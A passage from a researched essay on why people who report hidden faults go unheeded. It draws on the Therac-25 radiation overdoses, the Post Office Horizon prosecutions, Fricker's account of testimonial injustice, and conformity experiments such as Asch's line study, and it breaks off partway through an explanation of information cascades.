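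| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Died of the overdose after five months |
| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000, from a later test | Died of the overdose after three weeks |
| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April of complications related to the overdose |

### What AECL told the hospitals

The Kennestone patient felt a "red-hot sensation" and told the technician, "You burned me." The technician replied that this was not possible. Someone had disabled the machine's printout, so there was no paper record of the treatment. The hospital's physicist, Tim Still, asked AECL whether the machine could fire its electron beam without the scanning that normally spreads it to a safe strength. Three days later AECL's engineers told him that it could not. In the accidents that investigators later explained, an unspread beam had burned the patients.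 AECL told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator, that Still had asked "some rather odd questions".

At Hamilton the machine stopped and displayed "no dose", so the operator pressed P, and kept doing so after each stop until the machine shut down. AECL accepted that its machine might be at fault in this case and sent an engineer. He and his colleagues could not reproduce the problem, but they suspected one of the small switches that sensed the turntable's position and redesigned that part of the system. On 1 August AECL wrote to four American users asking them to check the turntable by eye, but did not mention that a patient had been hurt. In September it told hospitals that the modifications had improved safety by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. AECL admitted in its final report to the FDA that it could not be sure of the cause. As with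 Volkswagen's software update, customers heard about an improvement without the fact they needed to understand its purpose.

That news misled the staff at Yakima three months later, when a patient developed red stripes on her hip. They considered the slotted trays that shape the beam, but had already thrown hers away. They ruled out her chemotherapy. When they learned that she slept with a heating pad, they X-rayed it, but its wires didn't match the stripes. At the end of January 1986 the hospital wrote to AECL. Leveson and Turner found that AECL replied with two pages of technical reasons why the Therac-25 could not have caused the injury, and added that there had "apparently been no other instances of similar damage". The hospital recorded the cause as unknown. Its physicist later wrote that the staff hadn't believed there had been an overdose because AECL had told them that safety had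 improved so much.

AECL's engineers also went to Tyler after the accident in March. They tested the machine for a day and couldn't make it fail, and one reportedly said it could not overdose a patient. The Tyler physicist, Fritz Hager, says he asked about other cases and that AECL's staff, including the quality assurance manager, told him they knew of none. By then AECL had investigated the Hamilton injury and answered the letter from Yakima, and by its own account it learned at about this time that the Kennestone patient was suing. Its engineers suggested that the Tyler patient had received an electric shock, but an independent firm found no electrical fault. The clinic put the machine back into service on 7 April, and the second Tyler patient received his overdose four days later.

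When the normal rate of an injury is close to zero, a second case on the same model is already strong evidence, even among only eleven machines. Yakima would have had that evidence if AECL had told it about Hamilton. The staff at Kennestone had never seen an overdose on this scale, which is one reason they were slow to recognise it. The invented example needed far more sites because its faults happen now and then anyway, and even a doubled rate would produce only four or five a year among eleven sites.

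### Malfunction 54

At Tyler, the operator had typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, a common slip because most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, returned to the bottom of the screen and started the beam. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", and the display showed a dose of 6 units instead of the 202 she had requested. She pressed P to continue. The patient, who had felt something like an electric shock, was getting up from the table when the second burst hit him. She couldn't see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

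The display was wrong because the radiation had overwhelmed the instruments that measured it. A sheet on the machine explained Malfunction 54 only as "dose input 2". An AECL technician later testified that this meant the dose was either too high or too low. Leveson adds that AECL had expected to use such messages only during its own development work.

When the same operator made the same correction on 11 April and got the same message, Hager took the machine out of service and began his own investigation. The operator remembered exactly what she had done. After many attempts, they found that the fault appeared only if they edited the prescription quickly, as an experienced operator would. Computing Cases' *How to Produce a Malfunction 54 on a [AECL] Therac-25 Linear Accelerator* reprints the instructions that Hager wrote. They amount to entering an X-ray treatment, running the cursor to the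 bottom of the screen, going straight back up to change X to E and the energy from 25 to 10, and then starting the beam. Hager had to practise before he was fast enough to do it at will. An AECL engineer telephoned the next day and said he couldn't reproduce the error. Hager explained that the edits had to be fast, and AECL then produced a similar malfunction on its own machine.

The software had failed in the following way.

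1. When the cursor reached the bottom of the screen, the software treated the prescription as complete and began to set the magnets that steer the beam, which took about eight seconds.
2. It should have looked for corrections throughout those eight seconds, but a programming mistake made it stop looking after the first short delay.
3. If the operator changed X to E after that, the new letter appeared on the screen and a separate part of the program moved the turntable to the electron position. The beam kept its X-ray settings.
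4. The program had no check that would detect the mismatch, so it allowed the treatment to start.

An engineer who typed at an unhurried pace would never have seen the fault, however long he tested the machine.

Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, then found the same mistake in the software of the older Therac-20. Whenever a new class of students practised on that machine, its fuses and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week. Borger worked out that the students' unusual ways of editing the screen were triggering the error, and that the machine's protective circuits were cutting off the beam. On the newer machine, which lacked this hardware protection, the same mistake was fatal. The comparison is about as close to a controlled test as accidents allow, and it suggests that AECL's decision to rely on software was as much to blame as the programmer's error.

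AECL wrote to users on 15 April, four days after the second Tyler accident, telling them to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and fix its switch with electrical tape so that nobody could use the key. The letter gave no reason. The FDA objected that it described neither the defect nor the danger, and made AECL write again.

The last accident had a different cause. While the operator was setting up a treatment, the software repeatedly added one to a counter, and it skipped a check on the turntable whenever the counter was zero. The counter could go no higher than 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. At Yakima in January 1987, an operator pressed the "set" button at that moment. AECL's engineers again could find no fault in the machine. The hospital's physicist ran test exposures with the turntable in the wrong position, and the film looked like one the operator had accidentally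 left under the patient. AECL spent another week checking the hardware before it turned to the software and found the flaw.

### When the maker doesn't know either

This history also supports an objection to blaming secrecy. The maker may have no proof to withhold, because it may be unable to tell a real fault from noise. AECL's engineers failed to reproduce the fault at Hamilton, Tyler and Yakima, and the software kept no record of what it had done, so nobody could look up the answer. GM's investigators did not know that their own company had changed the switch. The unchanged part number may not have been meant to deceive, either. The head of Delphi, which supplied the switch, told lawmakers that only 40% of the 120,000 design changes carmakers had requested in the previous year came with a new number, according to WardsAuto's *GM, Delphi Testify on Ignition Switch; Industry Issue May Exist*.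 Anthropic has also had difficulty reproducing faults that users of its AI models reported.

The objection is right about the cause of the overdoses. AECL didn't understand the Tyler fault until Hager explained how to produce it, which he could do because he had the machine, two accidents and an operator with a good memory. But AECL had the list of complaints, and it could have told Yakima about Hamilton without knowing the cause. A burned patient could not be dismissed as routine, as 40 daily stoppages could. Perhaps the staff who denied knowing of other cases were lying, or perhaps nobody had told them, since FDA investigators found that AECL had no system for following up reports of suspected accidents. Either way, a hospital trying to explain an injury did not learn about the other cases.

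AECL also treated its own failure to find a fault as proof that there was none, and told three hospitals, in one form or another, that an error was impossible. But an engineer who can't reproduce an error after a day of trying has learned only about the conditions he tried.

The hospitals eventually pooled their evidence. Users formed a group in 1986, and at its first meeting everyone complained about the lack of information. AECL's representative answered that the company did not want to spread rumours. That is a respectable reason while a report is unconfirmed, but it doesn't justify withholding news of an injury serious enough for AECL to have modified its machines. At a second meeting, in March 1987, users, regulators and AECL went through all six accidents and agreed on a list of changes in one day. The users also asked for an audit trail, which AECL said the computer had too little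 memory to support, and for access to the source code, which AECL refused. In February, the FDA had already had AECL recommend that hospitals stop using the machine for routine treatment. The final modifications included the independent hardware protection that AECL had left out. Leveson and Turner conclude that users found the problems and forced AECL to respond. Shared incident databases are an attempt to make this pooling of evidence routine.

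Memory no longer limits record-keeping. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, writes that audit trails are now common, but that in fields such as aviation they collect so much data that people struggle to see a problem until after a serious accident. A company can therefore hold all 400 reports from the invented example and still honestly say that it knows of no defect, if nobody there has added them up. Outsiders cannot add them up unless the company releases them.

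Secrecy explains why Still, who asked the right question, could not answer it. It explains less well why the technician at Kennestone dismissed the patient's complaint. While her skin was still warm to the touch, the patient said that the machine had burned her, and the technician told her this was impossible before anyone had looked for any evidence.

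## The view that people are judged by their standing

The technician at Kennestone may simply have trusted the machine, but a listener can also reject a claim because of who makes it. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term "testimonial injustice" for cases where prejudice about who a speaker is leads a listener to believe her less than the evidence warrants. If such prejudice is common, better evidence won't help an objector much, because the listener already doubts her before she presents it.

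### Fricker's two kinds of injustice

Fricker's main example comes from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Tom Robinson, a black man in Alabama in the 1930s, is on trial for raping a white woman. Her bruises suggest that a left-handed man hit her, and Robinson's left arm is useless. The jurors can see the arm, but their prejudice stops them from giving this evidence any weight, and they convict him. Fricker considers this resistance to evidence the mark of a prejudice, and she attributes it to some emotional stake the person has in the prejudice.

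The prejudice can concern a research method as well as race or sex. Fricker describes journal referees who dogmatically dislike a certain method and are unfair to anyone who uses it. She treats this as a less central case, because the author probably won't meet the same disbelief elsewhere in his life. The physicists who ignored a paper partly because of its author and journal might fit this description, unless their feel for what to take seriously is as reliable as they think.

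Fricker doesn't count every case of wrongly disbelieving someone as a testimonial injustice. If a listener distrusts a man because he won't look her in the eye, and he is in fact honest but shy, Fricker calls this an innocent error, because the listener had a fair reason that happened to mislead her. So the fact that an objector was right and nobody believed her doesn't by itself show that she suffered a testimonial injustice.

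Fricker's related idea, hermeneutical injustice, concerns people who can't make sense of their own experience, or explain it to others, because their society lacks the concept they need. Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s because a professor kept molesting her. When she claimed unemployment benefit, she had to state why she had left. She could find no better words than "personal reasons", and she lost the claim. Other women then told her of similar experiences, and together they settled on the term "sexual harassment", which gave later complainants a reason that officials could record.

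The most direct way to tell prejudice from reasonable doubt is to keep the report the same and change the speaker. Psychologists can do this with invented job applications, but it is rarely possible with historical cases. Knowing who turned out to be right is not enough, but one can also look at how the doubters responded as reports accumulated. Reasonable doubters should become less doubtful when independent people describe the same thing, and they should check the claim when checking is easy and a mistake would be serious. Doubters who treat each new report as coming from one more unreliable person have stopped learning from reports. The British Post Office did something close to this for well over a decade.

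### The Horizon shortfalls

Most British post offices belong to sub-postmasters, self-employed people who often run the branch alongside a shop. According to the first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report (2025), the Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon in about September 1999 and had it in every branch by early 2002. The supplier is now part of the Japanese technology firm Fujitsu. Horizon recorded each sale and payment and calculated how much cash and stock a branch should hold. At the end of each accounting period, the sub-postmaster counted the cash and stock. If the total was less than Horizon's figure, the Post Office expected the sub-postmaster to pay the shortfall.

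The contract made sub-postmasters liable for losses caused by their own carelessness or error. In practice, the Post Office treated any shortfall as such a loss, so their liability depended on Horizon's figures, which were sometimes wrong.

A fault discovered in 2015 shows how easily a false shortfall could arise. A sub-postmistress at Dalmellington in Scotland was moving £8,000 in cash to a small part-time branch. She recorded its arrival and pressed Enter, but the screen didn't close, so she pressed Enter three more times. Horizon recorded £8,000 all four times. It now showed £32,000 at the branch, but she had only £8,000, so she appeared to be £24,000 short. Fujitsu later found that the same thing had happened in 88 branches over five years. Staff had corrected most of the cases, but no one had traced the common cause.

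The receipts and payments mismatch, which appeared in 2010 as branches moved to a new version called Horizon Online, was harder to notice.

1. At the end of an accounting period, Horizon found a difference between its figure and the branch's count, and asked the user to move it into a holding account.
2. If the user pressed Cancel at that point, Horizon wiped the difference from the branch's records but left it in the Post Office's central accounts.
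3. If the user then carried on into the next period without logging out, the branch appeared to balance. The central accounts still showed money missing, or money the sub-postmaster was owed.

Post Office and Fujitsu staff met in 2010 to discuss what to do about the problem. Notes of the meeting put the damage so far at about 40 branches and £20,000; a later count found 62 branches. Nobody had told the branches. The notes list risks of the problem becoming widely known, including that branches would lose confidence in Horizon, that it might affect court cases in which sub-postmasters disputed Horizon's data, and that it would help others blame the system for future shortfalls.

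The staff at the meeting considered three remedies. Fujitsu could write a correcting entry into each branch's accounts, but according to the notes this might lead to questions about tampering and would have "moral implications" if nobody told the branch. The Post Office could correct its central accounts and then recover or refund the money through its usual process, which might reveal that Horizon could lose data. Or it could write off the whole sum, at the expense of sub-postmasters who were owed money. The staff recommended the second. They had accepted at once that Horizon had made a mistake. Because the amounts were small and the discussion was mostly sensible, it is good evidence of what people inside took for granted.

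They also took it for granted that Fujitsu could alter a branch's accounts from outside. Its support staff had been able to do so since the early years. Richard Roll, a former member of that team, told the BBC programme *Panorama* in 2015 that he and his colleagues used to enter branches' systems to fix faults without the sub-postmaster knowing. In the older version of Horizon, some entries made this way looked as if they came from the branch's own counter. The Post Office replied in 2015 that neither it nor Fujitsu could edit the transactions that branches recorded. Few individual shortfalls have been traced to remote access. It mattered mainly because it undermined investigators' repeated argument that only someone in the branch could be responsible for missing money.

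### What sub-postmasters were told

The inquiry found that sub-postmasters started complaining almost as soon as Horizon arrived. They were supposed to ring a helpline. Jo Hamilton, who ran the shop and post office in the Hampshire village of South Warnborough, rang about a shortfall of about £2,000. She followed the instructions she was given, and the shortfall doubled while she watched. Lee Castleton of Bridlington rang 91 times. Hamilton, like many others, was told that nobody else was having this trouble.

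From 2005 Horizon had no button for disputing a shortfall. To start trading in the next period, a sub-postmaster had to pay in the money or agree to settle it later. Some who could afford neither declared cash they didn't have, hoping the error would correct itself. Those declarations were false accounting, which is a crime.

The sub-postmasters mostly lacked information rather than a concept, so Wood's case is a much better example of Fricker's second idea. The concept of a software bug was already familiar, and Fujitsu's engineers used it every day. Several sub-postmasters said outright that the computer was wrong, but they had no particular bug to point to. The forms and menus, however, had options for money that someone had lost, owed or stolen, but no option for a loss that had never happened. The inquiry's chair, the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, now calls such losses "illusory",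 a more useful word than any a sub-postmaster could have found on the screen in 2005.

The criminal process then damaged sub-postmasters' standing further. The Post Office could bring its own prosecutions, and it often charged people with both theft and false accounting. Williams explains that a lawyer would almost always have warned that a theft conviction probably meant prison, while pleading guilty to the lesser charge of false accounting would probably bring a suspended or community sentence. Hamilton pleaded guilty to false accounting, although the Post Office's own investigator had found no evidence that she stole anything. After a plea like hers, anyone who doubted what a sub-postmaster said about Horizon could point out that she had admitted to dishonesty.

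Williams estimates that UK courts convicted about 1,000 people on Horizon evidence. Another 50 to 60 people, possibly more, were prosecuted but not convicted. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* puts the number who went to prison at 236. Thousands more lost their branches or paid for losses that did not exist. By mid-2025, about 10,000 people were eligible for compensation.

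Families told the Post Office that 13 people had killed themselves because of Horizon shortfalls, six of them former sub-postmasters. Williams lacked the medical evidence to confirm the cause, but he considers it a real possibility. At least 59 other people told the inquiry that they had contemplated suicide, and ten of them had attempted it.

### The presumption that a computer was working

English law made it harder still for the accused to blame the computer. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer's output in court to show that the machine had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the output. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, recommended repealing the section without a replacement, and Parliament did so in 1999. Since then courts have presumed that a computer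 was working unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) paraphrases the rule as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise.

The presumption is rebuttable. If the accused can show that the software may have gone wrong, the prosecution has to prove that it didn't. The prosecution must still prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. But in a Horizon case the first step was to prove that money had gone missing, and the presumption let the prosecution do this without proving that the software had worked. The accused had to produce evidence that it might have failed, and Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* argues that such evidence is rarely available to anyone without access to the system. The Post Office had that access. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer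 evidence law* says the Post Office knew of bugs that no operator could have seen and did not disclose them to the people it prosecuted.

The Post Office accused Seema Misra of stealing about £74,000 from her branch in West Byfleet, Surrey, and she blamed Horizon. Her trial opened in October 2010, within weeks of the discussions about the receipts and payments mismatch bug, but nobody told her lawyers about the bug. The jury convicted her, and she was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. Afterwards, a Post Office lawyer wrote to colleagues that he hoped the verdict would stop other defendants from joining the "Horizon bashing bandwagon".

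The barrister Paul Marshall, who has represented sub-postmasters, traces the rule to two mistaken beliefs that he attributes to the Law Commission: that most computer errors are obvious to the operator, and that most come from what the operator typed. The mismatch bug contradicts the first belief, since it showed the user a balanced account. Still, the repeal had a practical reason. The Ministry of Justice points out that computer evidence is now part of a great many prosecutions, including very large numbers of driving cases, and a court that had to hear proof about every device would get through far fewer cases.

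The number of convictions the presumption caused is uncertain. Boing Boing's *Courts in UK may stop treating computer data as legally infallible* (2024) says that lawyers apparently never invoked it in Horizon cases, but suggests that it affected them anyway. Computer Weekly's *The cause of the Post Office Horizon scandal* calls it the issue in Misra's trial. These accounts are compatible if the presumption had most of its effect before defendants reached court. A defendant whose lawyer says that the court will assume Horizon is right has a strong reason to plead guilty, and a guilty plea leaves no argument about the presumption on the record. Computer Weekly's *Change to rules on computer evidence will be an ‘outcome’* says that the Post Office had "emphatically supported" the change during the consultation.

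The government consulted on the presumption between January and April 2025 and promised to publish a summary of the replies. In February 2026 the Labour peer Baroness Chakrabarti tried to use the Victims and Courts Bill to make prosecutors show that their software was reliable, as Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records. She proposed a milder version on 10 March. It would have abolished the presumption and allowed computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if the court thought nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable.

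Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative who had campaigned for the sub-postmasters since he was an MP, supported Chakrabarti. He told the Lords that France, Germany and India all had stricter rules, by the minister's own account, and that their criminal courts still functioned. But a meeting had left him with the impression that the minister was determined to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. Parallel Parliament reports that Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment because of the minister's engagement, but warned that "the devil will be in the detail". The bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (2026). Reform therefore depends on the content of the new rules, and until they change the law, a defendant in Misra's position would face the same disadvantage.

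### How the sub-postmasters came to be believed

Alan Bates ran a branch in Llandudno, north Wales, and from 2000 he told the Post Office that Horizon was producing shortfalls he couldn't explain. He refused to accept liability for them, and the Post Office ended his contract in 2003. He set up a website and began to hear from others. In May 2009 the trade magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven sub-postmasters, and people who had believed for years that they were the only one could read about someone else. Bates and other sub-postmasters founded the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance later that year. The complaints carried more weight together, even if each complainant had a poor reputation.

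Members of Parliament took up the cause, and under pressure from them the Post Office hired Second Sight, a firm of forensic accountants, in 2012. In its interim report in July 2013, the firm said it had so far found no evidence of system-wide problems, a phrase the Post Office repeated often. It also disclosed two bugs that the Post Office had told it about, the mismatch and another that had affected 14 branches. By then, the Post Office was publicly admitting that Horizon could get a branch's accounts wrong, while still denying that this explained anyone's shortfall. It stopped prosecuting on Horizon data that autumn. A mediation scheme followed, and the Post Office ended Second Sight's appointment in 2015, shortly before the firm delivered a much more critical final report.

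About 555 claimants then sued. Unlike the magazine and the accountants, the court could order disclosure, and the claimants' expert was able to search Fujitsu's internal fault records. In March 2019, Mr Justice Fraser ruled largely in the claimants' favour on what the contract meant. During the second trial, the Post Office asked him to stand down for apparent bias. He refused, and Sir Peter Coulson, an appeal judge, would not let the Post Office challenge that decision. Rose (2026) reports in *Coulson persuaded not to speak out over Post Office slur* that someone suggested Coulson had backed Fraser because they were friends.

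In his second ruling, the Horizon Issues judgment of December 2019, Fraser found that bugs could cause false shortfalls and had done so many times, that the original Horizon had not been remotely robust, and that Fujitsu could change branch data without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. He compared the Post Office's denials to insisting that the earth is flat. Until that case, the Post Office had publicly maintained that no system error could explain the shortfalls, according to Global Relay's *Pressure grows to rethink UK legal stance on computer evidence*.

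The judgment didn't clear most of the convicted. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including those of Hamilton and Misra, but by the start of 2024 the total was still only around a hundred. Then ITV broadcast the drama *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, and more than ten million people watched it in the first week of January. By May Parliament had passed a law that overturned around 900 convictions, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office chair defends ‘inappropriate and harmful’ position on Capture appeals*. The inquiry had revealed a good deal in the meantime, but the central fact about Horizon had been public for four years. The biggest change that January was in how the public saw the sub-postmasters, which is probably the best evidence in the affair that standing matters separately from proof.

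### Prejudice, missing records or self-interest

There was certainly prejudice inside the Post Office. In October 2009 its managing director, Alan Cook, wrote in an email that in a recession "subbies with their hand in the till choose to blame the technology". He told the inquiry in 2024 that he would regret the phrase for the rest of his life. The email came a few months after Computer Weekly's article, and it shows how prejudice can persist despite contrary evidence, because on Cook's theory more complaints meant only that there were more thieves. Investigators also used a form that sorted suspects by race in offensive terms that were decades out of date. The form shows racism in the organisation, but establishing that racism decided who was disbelieved would require comparing how the Post Office treated people of different backgrounds with similar shortfalls.

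Some suspicion was reasonable. Williams accepts that sub-postmasters and their staff did sometimes cause shortfalls by mistake, and a person who has stolen from a till has every reason to blame the computer. But a thief has much less reason to ring a helpline about the missing money before anyone has noticed it, let alone 91 times. At little cost compared with a trial, an investigator trying to tell thieves from victims could have checked the helpline's records and then asked Fujitsu for its full log of the branch's transactions. The Post Office was entitled to request this log but in many prosecutions never obtained it.

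Fricker's view fits less well when we compare how the Post Office treated different speakers. It readily believed Fujitsu's engineers when they reported a bug, although the engineers had logs as evidence and the sub-postmasters didn't. It also prosecuted some of its own counter staff, such as Tracey Felstead, so the disbelief was not confined to self-employed shopkeepers. People of high standing fared little better once they said in public that Horizon was at fault. The Post Office dismissed the accountants it had chosen, and then tried to remove a High Court judge from the case. If low standing had been the main obstacle, the Post Office should have believed the accountants and the judge.

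In August 2010 a Post Office manager, Rod Ismay, wrote an internal report defending Horizon. It advised against an independent review, partly because the Post Office would have to disclose the findings in court, and any sign that it doubted its own system would mean halting its prosecutions. The Post Office therefore had an interest in not looking for faults, whoever was complaining. The police are still investigating whether it went as far as deliberately discrediting people. By the time of Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*, they had interviewed 13 of 53 people of interest under caution, and they hope to send files to prosecutors by early 2028.

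Judges and juries, by contrast, had no stake in Horizon. Castleton defended himself when the Post Office sued him over a shortfall of about £26,000, and in 2007 the judge found that the losses were real. Castleton had no expert and none of Fujitsu's fault records, so he could not show the judge evidence of a specific error. Fricker would probably have to call the judge's mistake an innocent error. The missing records explain most of the outcome, and the 50 to 60 people who escaped conviction suggest that courts were willing to consider the argument that Horizon was at fault.

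Why people were disbelieved seems to depend on who disbelieved them. Missing records and the presumption explain most of what happened in court, while the Post Office's interest explains most of what its managers did. Prejudice made the managers' position comfortable because it let them explain the shortfalls without examining the software. These conclusions are provisional. Williams has said that senior and junior Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that Horizon could make errors, but he has left the supporting evidence for later volumes. By mid-November 2026 the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry had published only the first volume. The others will appear together, on a date not yet announced, after the people they criticise have had a chance to respond.

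The neighbours fit Fricker's account best because they had no money or reputation invested in Horizon. Many sub-postmasters met abuse in the street after a conviction, or merely after losing a contract, and at first a neighbour could say that the Post Office must have had its reasons. But Williams found that many acquitted sub-postmasters were ostracised too, especially where the village had lost its post office.

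## The view that groups turn on the person who objects

According to this view, people take their opinions from those around them and turn on whoever disturbs the agreement. An objector can then fail even if she has good evidence and nobody looked down on her before she spoke. Neighbours who shunned an acquitted sub-postmaster, for example, may have been copying the rest of the village. Psychologists have tested parts of this idea in laboratories since the early 1950s. Economists have since worked out how people can settle on the same wrong answer without pressuring one another.

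### Asch's lines

The psychologist Solomon Asch seated a student in a group and asked each member in turn to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a reference line. The other members secretly worked for the experimenter. The student answered second to last, and on most trials he heard everyone before him give the same wrong answer. Asch reports in *Opinion and social pressure* (1955) that people who did the task alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time. When the group was wrong, his 123 subjects gave a wrong answer 36.8% of the time on average.

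Many of the subjects who went along with the group knew it was wrong. When subjects heard the others' answers but wrote down their own privately, they almost never conformed, according to a psychology textbook from Macmillan. A group that looks united against one dissenter may therefore include several people who silently agree with the dissenter.

About a quarter of the subjects never gave in. In an early report, Asch (1952) complained that other psychologists had dwelt on "slavish submission" to groups and neglected people's capacity for independence.

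He also found that subjects made only a quarter as many mistakes when one confederate gave the correct answers. When the confederate instead chose a line even further from the correct length than the majority's choice, subjects still made mistakes only 9% of the time, so apparently it was enough for someone to break the agreement.

When the Post Office told sub-postmasters that nobody else was having trouble with Horizon, it put them in the position of Asch's lone student facing a unanimous majority. That majority did not exist, because other sub-postmasters were having trouble too. Computer Weekly's stories later gave them allies as well as adding to the evidence.

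Researchers have repeated Asch's experiment many times, mostly with American students. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, cite a review of 44 close replications with an average error rate of 25%. They ran their own version at the University of Bern, with five confederates in each group, and analyzed the answers of 202 subjects. Subjects gave the wrong answer on 33% of the trials in which the group did, with rates ranging from 10% on one trial to 47% on another. A second set of subjects earned one Swiss franc for every correct answer, and their error rate was 25%.

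Franzen and Mader also asked five political questions. When the confederates said that Swiss trade unions should have more power, 72% of subjects agreed, but only 29% did when the confederates said the opposite. Across the five questions, the group's answer shifted the share of subjects saying yes by an average of 38 percentage points. Intelligence and self-esteem made no reliable difference to how often subjects gave in to the group when judging the lines.

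### Smoke in the waiting room

In an experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, students did not have to contradict anyone who had already spoken, as Asch's subjects did. They filled in a questionnaire while smoke came into the room through a vent. Of those who were alone, 75% reported the smoke before the experiment ended after six minutes. When two confederates were in the room and ignored the smoke, only 10% of students reported it.

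Latané and Darley also put three real students in the room together. If each had been as likely to report the smoke as a student who was alone, at least one would have reported it in 98% of the groups (1 − 0.25³), but someone did in only 38%. Students who did not report it had decided that it was, for example, steam or vapour from the air conditioning. Each saw that the others looked calm and took this as a sign that nothing was wrong, while his own calm appearance gave them the same impression.

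Later work broadly supports the finding. Barleben and O'Mahony's *Bystander Effect* describes a 1981 review of experiments on helping, which found that people helped more often when alone than in groups in 48 of 56 comparisons. About 75% of those alone helped, compared with less than 53% of those in groups. It also matters who needs help. In a later experiment, Manchester United supporters were more likely to help a fallen jogger in their own team's shirt than one in a Liverpool shirt or a plain one. When the researchers prompted other United supporters to think of themselves as football fans in general, they helped a jogger in a Liverpool shirt as often as one in a United shirt.

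Results from outside the laboratory are more encouraging. Skeptoid, a podcast about popular beliefs, reports a study of video recordings of public conflicts in which at least one bystander stepped in about 90% of the time, and more often when more people were present. This is partly compatible with the experiments, because each person in a crowd may be less likely to act, yet with enough people somebody usually will. A fight is also easy to recognize, whereas the students could tell themselves that the smoke was steam. Most hidden changes are ambiguous, like the smoke. For example, operators of the Therac-25 who saw their colleagues press P after every stoppage had good reason to think that stoppages were normal.

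### Disliking the dissenter and the messenger

These experiments help explain why few people object. In 1951, Stanley Schachter studied what happens to someone who does. He set up discussion clubs for students and gave them the case of a young delinquent. Most members favoured treating him leniently. Schachter had planted three confederates in each club. One agreed with the majority throughout, one began by disagreeing and let the others persuade him, and one argued for harsh punishment and never changed his position.

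Members at first directed much of their talk at the man who held out, trying to change his mind. When Schachter later asked them to rank one another in case the club had to shrink, they put the man who held out last. They also tended to give him the dullest committee work. Members were about as accepting of the confederate who had come round as of the one who had agreed all along. They therefore seem to have held the man's persistence against him more than his original opinion.

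The experiment has been replicated less than its fame suggests. FORRT's *Deviation, rejection, and communication*, an entry in a register of replications, lists one attempt, from 2014, with mixed results. Members again voted against the dissenter, but less strongly. The result for committee work did not replicate, but the pattern of who talked to whom tended in the direction Schachter had reported.

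Objectors also bring bad news, and people dislike those who bring it even when they are plainly not responsible for it. In an experiment in *Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019), participants found the person who announced the result of a random draw less likeable if the result was bad, but they didn't extend the dislike to a bystander. ZME Science adds that when a research assistant told participants they had guessed wrong, they suspected the assistant of hoping they would get it wrong.

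John and colleagues think people want an explanation for bad luck and find one in whoever is nearest. Participants who disliked the messenger more were also more inclined to believe he had bad motives, and they disliked him less when they learned that he meant well. Listeners may therefore already be wondering about an objector's motives when she accuses a company of bad ones. She is probably worse off than the messenger, because she chose to deliver the news. But these experiments measured liking, and people can dislike a messenger and still believe what he tells them.

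### Objecting after the change

People who object to a hidden change nearly always do so after it has taken effect, and some evidence suggests that this is a bad time to object. The psychologist Kristin Laurin (2018) surveyed people just before and just after three changes. According to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*, she questioned 29 San Francisco residents the day before the city's ban on plastic water bottles took effect and 50 in the following week, and found more favourable attitudes in the second survey. She found a similar shift when Ontario banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, and when Donald Trump became president in 2017. Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* reports that even people who had wanted another president, or had disliked Trump's performance at the inauguration, tended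 to view him more favourably once he was in office.

Laurin's explanation is that people come to accept whatever has become part of present reality. A few days is too short for most of them to learn much about how a measure works in practice.

The first study was small, and the third has another possible explanation. Other researchers randomly chose some Americans and encouraged them to watch Trump's inaugural address and his first speech to Congress. The Center for Effective Government reports that those people were more likely to call him presidential, so some of the shift Laurin saw may have come from the ceremony. The British Psychological Society's *Unpopular policies get easier ride once passed* describes an experiment that avoids this problem. In it, 719 people imagined a 30% tax increase on cars, alcohol or meat. They felt angrier when told to think of the increase as planned than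 when told it was already in force.

People sometimes resist a measure that has taken effect. *How do I carry all this now?*, a study of Chile's 2019 ban on plastic bags, found strong public resentment and many shoppers who refused to accept the ban. Whether people think a restriction is certain seems to matter. Laurin and colleagues, in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, found that people who believed a restriction was sure to come viewed it more favourably than a control group did. When the restriction might not take effect, people viewed it less favourably and valued the threatened freedom more.

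When a maker announces a change in advance, users are most inclined to resist while the change is still uncertain. A maker that says nothing avoids that period, because the change is already in place by the time an objector finds it. Laurin's findings do not carry over directly, because her subjects knew about the measures, and people can't come to terms with a change they haven't heard of. The effect should begin when users learn of the change, and anger at the concealment may then outweigh it. If the effect does hold for products, an objector should do better if she can persuade people that the maker might still reverse the change.

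### Cascades without pressure

The experiments so far involve discomfort, fear or dislike. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that people can follow a group without any of these. In an information cascade, people reasonably follow those who chose before them and ignore their own information.

To apply their model to a hidden change, suppose that users of a program say in turn whether it has changed. At first, each thinks a change is as likely as not. Each has private evidence, such as her own recent experience with the program, that is right 70% of the time. Users hear the earlier answers but not the evidence behind them, and they care only about being right.

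1. The first user has nothing but her own evidence, so she says what it suggests.
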